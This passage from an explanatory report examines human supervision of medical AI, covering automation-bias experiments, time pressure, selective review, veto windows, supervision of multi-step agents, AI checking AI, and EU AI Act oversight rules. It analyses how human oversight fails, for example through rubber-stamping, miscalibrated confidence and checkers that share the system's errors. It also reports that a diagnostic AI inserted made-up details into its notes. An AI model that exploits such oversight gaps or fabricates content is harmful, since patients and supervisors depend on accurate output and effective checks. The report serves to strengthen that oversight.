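In the shared and autonomous designs, the agent followed rules based on the participant's values. Before seeing any patients, she had said whether age, profession, gender or family situation should give a patient priority. The agent gave a severely ill patient 3 points, a moderately ill one 2 and a mildly ill one 1, then added or subtracted a quarter of a point for each preference. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care. The participant therefore had real influence over the decisions, since two of her preferences could be enough to move a moderately ill patient from the ward to intensive care.

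Seven people took part in the study in the Netherlands in November 2020. Three worked in hospitals and four had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross. The paper's introduction calls them ambulance nurses, but its methods section doesn't. The participants thought aloud as they worked, answered questionnaires and gave interviews.

Participants felt in control and responsible in the advice design. In the shared design, they liked being able to overrule the agent, but most found it hard to keep track, partly because the agent could fill a bed they were counting on. The autonomous design made all of them uncomfortable, and they didn't feel responsible for its decisions. None felt that setting the agent's values beforehand gave them control, even when they could see that it followed those values. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel less control and responsibility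 when the consequences of their actions take longer to appear.

The agent could explain its choices, but participants seldom used the explanations during the task, mostly because they lacked time. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said. Afterwards they all called the explanations useful. The researchers had intended the explanations partly to prevent excessive trust, but they suspect that some participants trusted the agent too much to read them.

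Feeling in control was also a poor sign of actually being in control. In the design where the agent gave advice, many participants took its disagreement as a signal to change their decision. They thought its advice reflected what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". The researchers had built the advice from the choices of ten non-experts.

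The study is too small to show how common any of these reactions are. Everyone tried the designs in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. The autonomous design also removed the power to overrule the agent, which could explain the loss of control just as well as the delayed consequences do. The study had no unhurried round for comparison, so the evidence that time pressure kept participants from reading explanations comes from their own accounts. Two participants thought patients arrived unrealistically fast.

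### When the clinician is right and the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence against it. It differs from perfunctory approval because a biased clinician may have studied the case carefully. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, a few participants said that some colleagues trusted the AI over their own assessment, and that others found it easy to click and move on without verifying the result.

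Interviews can't show how often this happens, but experiments with known right answers can measure how far wrong advice misleads people. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and a real product that erred this often might lose radiologists' trust in daily use.

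Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average.

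The physicians had 75 minutes (more than 12 minutes per case), which is far longer than checks take in a busy department. So a supervisor can have time to think and still follow bad advice. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, found automation bias in every group except physicians with at least 11 years of experience. If a hospital has junior staff check the AI's advice because its senior doctors are busy, it is relying on the people whom wrong advice misleads most.

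### Does hurrying make it worse?

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate shown. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the threshold for a form of DNA sequencing.

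In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone ended up on the wrong side of the threshold with the AI. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, as 19 occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting errors were larger with the countdown (28 percentage points from the true value instead of 19), but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that experts relied on the AI more when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their reliance averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

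Relying on the AI more when time is short can be sensible, since the average error under the countdown was 15.3 percentage points without AI and 12.2 with it. But the experts didn't follow the AI selectively enough. Of the 67 estimates that crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, 38 became wrong and 29 became right.

The experiment may also not accurately measure the effect of real time pressure. Some experts would have changed their estimates after two weeks even without AI. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a hospital usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. They cite one earlier study outside medicine in which people relied on automation more under time pressure, and another in which they relied on it less.

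An issue brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes automation bias as a particular danger under time pressure or a high workload. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, also lists time pressure among the reasons clinicians accept wrong suggestions. These general accounts are plausible, but they tend to sound more certain than Rosbach and colleagues' results, which support a modest increase in reliance better than a surge in errors. Time pressure can also weaken supervision without any bias, since a reviewer with a long queue has good reason to check fewer drafts.

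### Making the clinician decide first

One remedy is to make supervisors pause before they accept an AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to consider an alternative diagnosis. With AI, the usual method is to hide the system's answer until the clinician has recorded her own.

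*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers who judged before seeing the AI's recommendation were more accurate when the AI was wrong and copied its misleading advice less often. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such interventions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But it also reports that three of them failed in a 373-person experiment on psychiatric violence risk, particularly among people less inclined to think hard about problems.

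The closest test for supervisors of clinical AI was also a failure. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but more than a third were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first, and the others gave their own before seeing it. Participants read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally zero.

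| AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with AI |
|---|---|
| 90% (first block) | 81% |
| 0% (last block) | 58% |

In the last block, participants who had decided first got 52% of answers correct, close to the 50% expected by chance, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. The first group's initial answers stayed as accurate as before while the AI failed, which means that many of them reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Their self-confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. When the experiment ended, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had declined, and 18 said they had noticed it when the researchers asked about changes.

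Participants could replay each recording as often as they liked, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the result. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture, and real malfunctions may be easier or harder to notice. Still, the experiment gives a hospital little reason to rely on a forced first answer alone.

The timing of the AI's advice made less difference in *From Tool to Teammate*, a diagnostic trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025). *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians did better with the AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether they received it before or after forming their own. In neither case did they clearly do better than the AI alone.

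Deciding first also takes extra time. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge this but give no figure, and neither do the other experiments described here. At a minimum, the supervisor needs the time to do the task unaided plus the time to compare answers. If a radiologist needs five minutes to read a film unaided and one more to compare her answer with the AI's, each film takes six minutes, which is longer than working without AI and twice as long as checking a draft in the earlier example.

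One way to save a supervisor time is to show her which recommendations to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. A traffic light takes very little time to read, but it will mislead the supervisor if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

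### Are clinicians a weak safeguard?

The law professor W. Nicholson Price II argues that regulators rely too much on a human in the loop. As The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his case, medical AI often has flaws that individual clinicians can't be expected to find. One system for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. Hospitals could test for such flaws, but many smaller ones lack the staff. Clinicians then have to do the checking, but they often lack the knowledge to judge an AI system, are prone to automation bias and have too little time, especially in poorly funded hospitals.

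Price wants hospitals to give clinicians narrower, clearly defined supervisory duties, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test whether systems are safe with minimal supervision, and experts to audit random samples of their output. That would make some systems usable where few clinicians are available to supervise them.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) show in their *BMJ* article *Clinician in the loop* why a doctor may approve an output she doubts. An endocrinologist thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, but the AI marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. If agreeing took ten seconds and disagreeing took ten minutes, she would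 have more reason to agree when her clinic was busy, even if she still thought the lump was harmless.

Julia Adler-Milstein, Donald Redelmeier and Robert Wachter argued in *JAMA* in 2024 that clinicians' vigilance is too limited to make them a dependable defence against AI errors. According to the AHRQ brief, people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. A radiologist who checks 20 drafts an hour encounters an error every two and a half hours on average if 2% of the drafts are wrong, but only every 50 hours, more than a working week, if 0.1% are wrong. The brief also notes that hospitals often buy AI to reduce clinicians' mental effort, and clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing its output less carefully.

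The main reply is that people catch errors that software misses, particularly when the software lacks information about the patient. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the 48 decisions where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 31 times.

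Those physicians were plainly doing more than approving whatever appeared on the screen. But when they thought that a source supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. Checking the sources is exactly what a conscientious supervisor would do, and here it may have misled her. (The wrong answers with plausible sources may also have been harder to reject for other reasons.)

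None of this tests errors of context directly. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues comes closer, because radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's clinical history. This shows that clinicians can use context well, but not how often they use it to correct a machine. Reading the history or talking to the patient also takes time, and a hurried supervisor is likely to skip these steps first. The reply is therefore a better argument for giving supervisors time than for keeping a signature on every output.

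### Blame without control

When a hurried supervisor misses an error, her signature makes her easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the supervisor takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and the organisations behind it.

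Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". To intervene, a supervisor has to understand that something is wrong and be able to change it. Whether she can depends partly on her employer, which decides how much time she has, what information she sees and who does what. Toro-Tobon and colleagues likewise object that keeping a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

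Holding a supervisor who is short of time responsible doesn't satisfy the tracing condition, which requires someone who understands the system and can rightly be blamed. Suppose a hospital allows one minute per film when each takes three minutes to judge. If its managers know this, much of the responsibility for a missed tumour is theirs, even though they never saw the film. The radiologist may still share it if she could have refused the pace or reported it and did neither. A colleague who has the full three minutes and approves the film without looking has a much weaker excuse.

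## How can supervision be reorganised to cause less delay?

A hospital can reduce the delay by having people check fewer outputs, or check them at a more convenient time, sometimes after the output has taken effect. The best evidence comes from randomised trials in breast screening, where software decides which mammograms need a second reader, and in diabetic eye screening, where software clears many patients without a doctor. Both arrangements saved specialists a lot of work. Letting an action go ahead unless someone objects saves time only on cases that nobody has finished checking, so it is less of a compromise between speed and control than it appears.

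### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

In selective review, people check only the cases flagged by a rule or by the system's own uncertainty. The software produces an answer and estimates how likely it is to be right. The answer takes effect immediately if this estimate is above a threshold; otherwise, a clinician decides the case herself.

The threshold determines both how much work the supervisor gets and how many errors nobody sees. As an invented example, suppose a system gets 40 of 1,000 cases wrong.

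| Confidence below which a person reviews the case | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors released unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 18 | 22 |
| 95% | 200 | 32 | 8 |
| 99% | 500 | 38 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% gives the clinician 150 more cases, about one in 11 of which is wrong. Raising it again to 99% gives her another 300, of which only one in 50 is wrong. At five minutes a case, those 300 cases take 25 hours to review and contain six errors, not all of which she will catch. The lowest-confidence cases probably take longer than five minutes each, as in the queue example where the reviewer saw only 30% of cases.

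A hospital can use the break-even rule to choose the threshold by letting e stand for the risk of error in the individual case. For the reviewer in the earlier example, if the wait does 0.25 units of harm, a review is worthwhile when the risk of error is above about 1.2%, so the threshold should be 98.8%. On a busy day, when the wait does one unit of harm, the threshold should drop to 97.5%. Whether a person reviews a patient's case would then depend partly on how many other patients came in that day, which would be hard to justify to the patient.

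All of this assumes that the confidence estimates are accurate, so that answers with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. The X-ray software that detects chest drains would break this assumption. It could pass an untreated collapsed lung as normal with high confidence, and the radiologist would never see the film, because selective review catches only errors made with low confidence.

### Fewer readings of each mammogram

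In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. They read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a shortage of radiologists in screening programmes.

A Swedish randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), used software to decide which examinations needed a second reading. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The radiologists could also use the software's output as they read. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination.

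*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0 cancers per 1,000, with 44% less reading work for the radiologists. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit, rather than of finding cancers that would never have caused harm.

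The final results also include interval cancers, which appear between screenings in women whose last mammogram seemed normal. These matter most for judging whether fewer readings put women at risk. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, which could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported reading was no worse. The share of all cancers detected at screening was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, meaning that 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear.

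MASAI is very good evidence that a hospital can remove some human checking without harming patients. Why it worked is less clear, because MASAI changed both how many radiologists read an image and what the software showed them. Radiologists may have found the extra cancers because the software helped them read the images, rather than because of how it allocated second readings.

Every image in MASAI had at least one human reader, so the number of readings could not have fallen by much more than half. To cut readings further, a programme would have to leave some images without a human reader, and MASAI can't show whether that is safe. The comparison of software versions on past mammograms from Norway gives some idea of the risk. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older version to 87.1%. Radiologists reading only the top-scoring images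 would have missed the rest. In a programme that finds five cancers per 1,000 women, that is about one missed cancer for every 3,100 women with the newer version and one for every 1,550 with the older.

In the same study, the software gave top scores to 44.5% of interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found at screening. Some of the women with these cancers might have benefited if the software had prompted a radiologist to look again. ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used software in this way. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and the software could send it to their consensus meeting even if neither had flagged it. This adds a check but doesn't remove the need for the second reading.

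In MASAI, one radiologist instead of two read the images of most women. If a programme had no one read low-scoring images, control over those images would move to the people who set the threshold. They would need to retest the threshold after every software update, because the same score meant something different in the two Norwegian versions.

### Checking after the consultation

With asynchronous review, a physician checks the AI's work after the patient has finished talking to it but before the result takes effect. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AMIE, a Google system that talks to patients by text.

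The AI first asks about the patient's symptoms and history. It then lists possible diagnoses and asks more questions to narrow them down. It summarises the patient's answers so that she can correct mistakes, and tells her that a physician will see the conversation. It must not give her individual medical advice, which means a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to her. Afterwards it drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. The physician sees both beside the full transcript, makes any edits, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

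In the trial, actors playing patients went through each of 60 invented cases three times, once with the AI, once with a primary care physician early in her career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians were also not allowed to give individual advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had taken the history.

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing one of the AI's cases than physicians in an earlier study of AMIE spent on a full text consultation. If a consultation took a hypothetical 20 minutes, a review would take 12, and a physician could handle five patients an hour instead of three. But the physicians in the two studies may have differed in ways that affected their speed. The reviewers also spent slightly longer on the AI's cases than on those of the human clinicians, probably because the AI wrote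 longer notes.

The review did not reliably improve the diagnoses. The physicians accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Independent raters judged that the physicians' edits made the diagnosis better in 6.7% of cases and worse in 21.7%. They also thought that the physicians had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. In the researchers' qualitative assessment, however, the physicians consistently corrected details that the AI had made up.

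On these results, the physician's time buys accountability and some protection against false details, but little diagnostic accuracy. That may be too pessimistic about trained supervisors, since Vedadi and colleagues gave the physicians no special training in the task. They also gave them only two ways to respond, and in interviews the physicians wanted more, such as calling the patient or ordering a test. (Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.)

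Asynchronous review makes the time condition easy to meet, because the physician doesn't have to keep up with a live conversation and nothing happens until she has decided. But the patient can wait hours for advice, which is tolerable for a rash but not for chest pain. If the patient finishes with the AI at ten in the morning and the physician turns to the case at six in the evening, the patient waits eight hours for advice that a consultation would have provided immediately.

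The physician also gives up hearing the patient directly. She can read the transcript, but to ask her own question she has to arrange another contact, which uses up much of the time she saved. But the AI covered 64.2% of the warning signs on the examiners' checklist, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians, so the history she receives may be fuller than one a hurried colleague would have taken.

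### Approving the system in advance

People can also decide beforehand which cases a system may handle and within what limits. The system then acts alone, and people check samples of its work. People exercise most of their control before the system acts, which applies Roorda's argument about military targeting to medicine.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised this approach for the first time, in IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. A member of staff photographs the patient's retinas, and the software reports that disease is present, that it is absent, or that the image is too poor to judge. No physician reads the image at that point. In the 900-patient trial that led to the authorisation, the software detected 87.2% of patients with the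 disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it.

Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, measured how much specialist time this kind of screening saves. They randomised 105 days at an eye clinic in Bangladesh. Eligible patients with diabetes had the AI examination every day. On 51 days, patients whom the software cleared didn't need to see a specialist. On the other 54, they saw one anyway.

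With the AI, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour, compared with 1.14 without it, an increase of 40%. Across all patients, the increase was 21%. According to the totals in the paper, specialists saw patients with diabetes at the same rate in both groups, about 1.12 an hour, and the gain came from 331 patients who never reached a specialist. The eligible patients who did reach one had more complex problems on average.

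Human graders also read the images, and by their standard the software detected 93.9% of the patients with the disease and cleared 84.0% of those without it. If these rates held on the intervention days, roughly five of the 331 patients sent home had disease that the software missed. The clinic scheduled about as many treatments per day with the AI (0.61) as without it (0.70), so the trial doesn't show that the extra capacity led to more treatment.

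The result depends a good deal on the setting. There were only three specialists and far more patients than they could see, so someone was always ready to take a free place. In a clinic with fixed appointments, the saved time is lost unless someone books another patient into it. Abramoff also founded the company that makes the software.

Giving patients immediate results can matter more than saving specialists' time. Abramoff and colleagues write that when an expert reads the images remotely after the patient has left, only about 30% of patients complete their care. A slow human check can therefore leave many people without the treatment they need.

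Specialists still control which patients are eligible (only those without symptoms or a history of the eye disease) and what happens to those the software flags. They no longer see the patients it clears, so they can't notice other eye problems in them. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that specialists also lose the continual feedback that checking provides. A hospital would have to pay for audits to recover some of that feedback.

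### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a gradual move from approving each case to checking samples. In a pilot that began around the start of 2026, an AI system from Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. The patient chooses a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed for her. The AI checks her prescription history, asks about side effects and changes in her health, and looks for drug interactions. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

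The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases of supervision for a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the system issues it. In phase three, people check only random samples. The state can change or cancel the pilot if the system isn't safe enough.

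In October 2026, Doctronic's pilot in Utah was still in phase one, which required a physician to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article. Early news reports had given the impression that the system was already working alone. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described renewals "without physician involvement", although it also said that doctors would review the first 250 in each class of drug. Doctronic has so far shown how often physicians agree with its system, but not how much time they could save if it did not need their approval.

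In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, she wanted more information first, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one of the two physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

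The 97% agreement rate is inflated because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could only raise the rate. Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The first physician would have withheld about six of those, and neither physician approved about two. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

The AI passed the remaining 28 requests to a physician, who thought about nine of them didn't need a physician's review. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more. This would save physicians time, but it moves the same kind of threshold as in the example with 1,000 cases, so the system would probably also approve some wrong renewals. The state said it was not in a hurry to make the system less cautious.

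Doctors' organisations object that renewing prescriptions without prior review would remove a chance to reassess patients. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years if nobody assessed them. The American College of Physicians argued that a renewal request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. It later removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

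Utah has since approved further pilots, one of which has a firm timetable for reducing review. In that pilot, Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams and gels, including to patients who have never used them. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, and reviews those for the next 400 in weekly batches after they go out. She then checks at least 10% once a month. In another pilot, August AI also renews prescriptions for long-term conditions, and it needs the state's written approval before reducing human review.

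Weekly review can still protect the individual patient if the harm develops slowly. Someone with a 90-day supply of the wrong tablets will have taken only a week's worth when the physician notices. Random sampling mostly protects future patients, because most prescriptions go unreviewed.

Small samples also provide little information about rare errors. If a physician finds nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 250 faultless cases it could still be as high as 1.2%. These are the upper limits of 95% confidence intervals, roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. If five of 1,000 prescriptions in a month are wrong, a 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including at least one of them.

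### Letting an action go ahead unless someone objects

A veto window is a fixed interval in which a supervisor can stop an action before the system carries it out. The system shows her what it is about to do, and she can approve it at once, change it or stop it. If she does nothing, the system acts when the interval ends.

A review window saves time only if the supervisor's silence counts as consent. If her silence stopped the action, she would have to approve every output, and the system would be as slow as one with her in the loop. The window also saves no time on cases she reviews before it closes, so all of the time saved comes from cases that take effect before she has finished reviewing them.

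In the earlier queue example, the reviewer receives 10 cases an hour and signs off on each one an average of 30 minutes after it arrives. Suppose the hospital adds a veto window, and she continues to work through the whole list in order.

| Veto window | Cases that take effect before she has reviewed them | Mean time until a case takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| None (she must approve) | 0% | 30 minutes |
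| 2 hours | 2% | 29 minutes |
| 1 hour | 14% | 26 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 61% | 12 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 85% | 5 minutes |

A long window saves almost no time, and a short one releases most cases unreviewed. The supervisor's average review takes five minutes, so a five-minute window could meet the time condition only if she noticed each case the moment it arrived and had no other work. The research group whose software assistant cancelled its weekly meeting after five minutes without a reply learned this without risk to anyone's health.

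Vedadi and colleagues describe a chat service called Mo that comes close to this design. A general practitioner must rate each of the AI's replies within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. A doctor who doesn't respond in time has failed to do her job, whereas in a veto window her silence would count as agreement. Mo's rule gives better control, but it requires someone to be on duty, and Vedadi and colleagues point out that the number of available clinicians then limits how many patients the service can treat.

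A veto window makes most sense when delay is dangerous, the action is easy to reverse and a supervisor is free to respond. Otherwise, it makes responsibility even harder to trace than careless approval does. A careless signature at least shows that someone was there, but silence looks the same in the record whether the supervisor agreed, was busy with another patient or had gone home. A hospital that uses veto windows should therefore record whether the supervisor opened each case, and count unopened cases as unreviewed.

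### Agents that carry out many steps

Some newer AI systems, usually called agents, plan and carry out a series of tasks. An agent might arrange a patient's discharge by ordering a blood test, updating the medication list, booking a follow-up appointment and writing to the family doctor. If the discharge takes eight steps and each waits 30 minutes for approval, supervision adds four hours. Approving the whole plan once adds only 30 minutes, but the plan may no longer be right if the blood test comes back abnormal.

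One sensible arrangement is for the supervisor to approve the plan, let the agent take any step it can easily undo, and require it to wait for her approval before any other step. The agent could draft a letter and reserve an appointment, but it would wait for approval before sending a prescription. The supervisor then needs to see what the agent has done, what information it used, and what it will do next. Seeing the completed actions lets her check whether the agent has kept to the plan, and seeing the next steps lets her prevent mistakes instead of only finding them afterwards. She has until the next step that she can't reverse, so the screen should show when that step is due.

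There is little evidence yet on how well clinicians can supervise such agents. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany. The participants expected agents to take over some routine administration and improve coordination, but also to create new work in monitoring, verifying results and dealing with exceptions. They expected to delegate actions while remaining responsible for them, and thought that meaningful human control would depend on how their employers organised the work. These are forecasts, and agents could need more or less attention than the participants expected.

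### AI that checks other AI

A second AI system could reduce human review because it can check the first almost instantly. During AMIE's conversation with a patient, a separate program already checks each message before it is sent and rewrites it up to three times if it contains individual medical advice.

None of the AI's conversations definitely contained individual advice, compared with 15% of those by physicians and 5% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Including less definite cases, 10% of the AI's conversations did. But only one rater judged each conversation. The trial also did not test AMIE without the checking program, so it can't show how much the checker contributed. Spotting advice in a message is also much easier than spotting a wrong diagnosis.

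An AI checker is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. If the first system is wrong in 4% of cases and the checker catches 80% of its errors, 0.8% of cases remain wrong. But if half of the errors come from information missing from the patient's record, and both systems rely on that record, the checker may catch none of those. Even if it still catches 80% of the other errors, 2.4% of cases remain wrong, three times as many. A hospital can discover this only if people with other information, such as the patient, check some of the cases that both systems passed.

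## What supervision do laws and professional rules require?

Most rules that apply to medical AI don't require a person to approve every output. The European Union's AI Act will require that people can monitor and stop high-risk systems, and American regulators have authorised software that reports results no specialist has read. Some narrower rules are stricter. British radiation regulations require a person to evaluate every X-ray, and California allows only clinicians to refuse care as medically unnecessary on an insurer's behalf. Few of these rules account for the harm that waiting can do to patients.

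### The European AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include most medical devices that use AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

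Nothing on this list requires a supervisor to approve each output. The same article does contain such a rule for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers wrote no similar rule for diagnoses. Oversight of medical systems only has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a supervisor on the loop can be enough.

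A hospital may still have to check every output if the developer's instructions require it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, from the same edition, organisations that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions for use. If those instructions require a radiologist to confirm each finding, a hospital that releases findings unchecked breaks the law, even though Article 14 might have allowed a system designed to work without that check.

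Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Together, the two articles cover the information, competence and power that meaningful human control requires, but neither mentions time. Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources, and the law sets no numerical limit that a radiologist could cite when objecting to the pace. The radiologist could still argue that "support" includes enough time, or that nobody can effectively oversee 60 films an hour if each takes three minutes to judge.

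The provision on automation bias looks weak for a similar reason. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act divides responsibility for the problem unevenly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. A developer can warn about the bias in a manual, but the hospital decides how many cases each user handles in a shift. Awareness of the bias may not help much anyway. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice from ChatGPT misled physicians who had just taken a 20-hour course on AI.

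Hospitals don't have to comply with either article yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The later date applies to most medical devices with AI, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

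Article 14's requirements for those devices could still change. *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, explains that the Commission had proposed to take medical devices out of most of the Act, but the Council and Parliament did not agree. Instead, the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit particular requirements, including those on human oversight, where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers.

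### Decisions without a person

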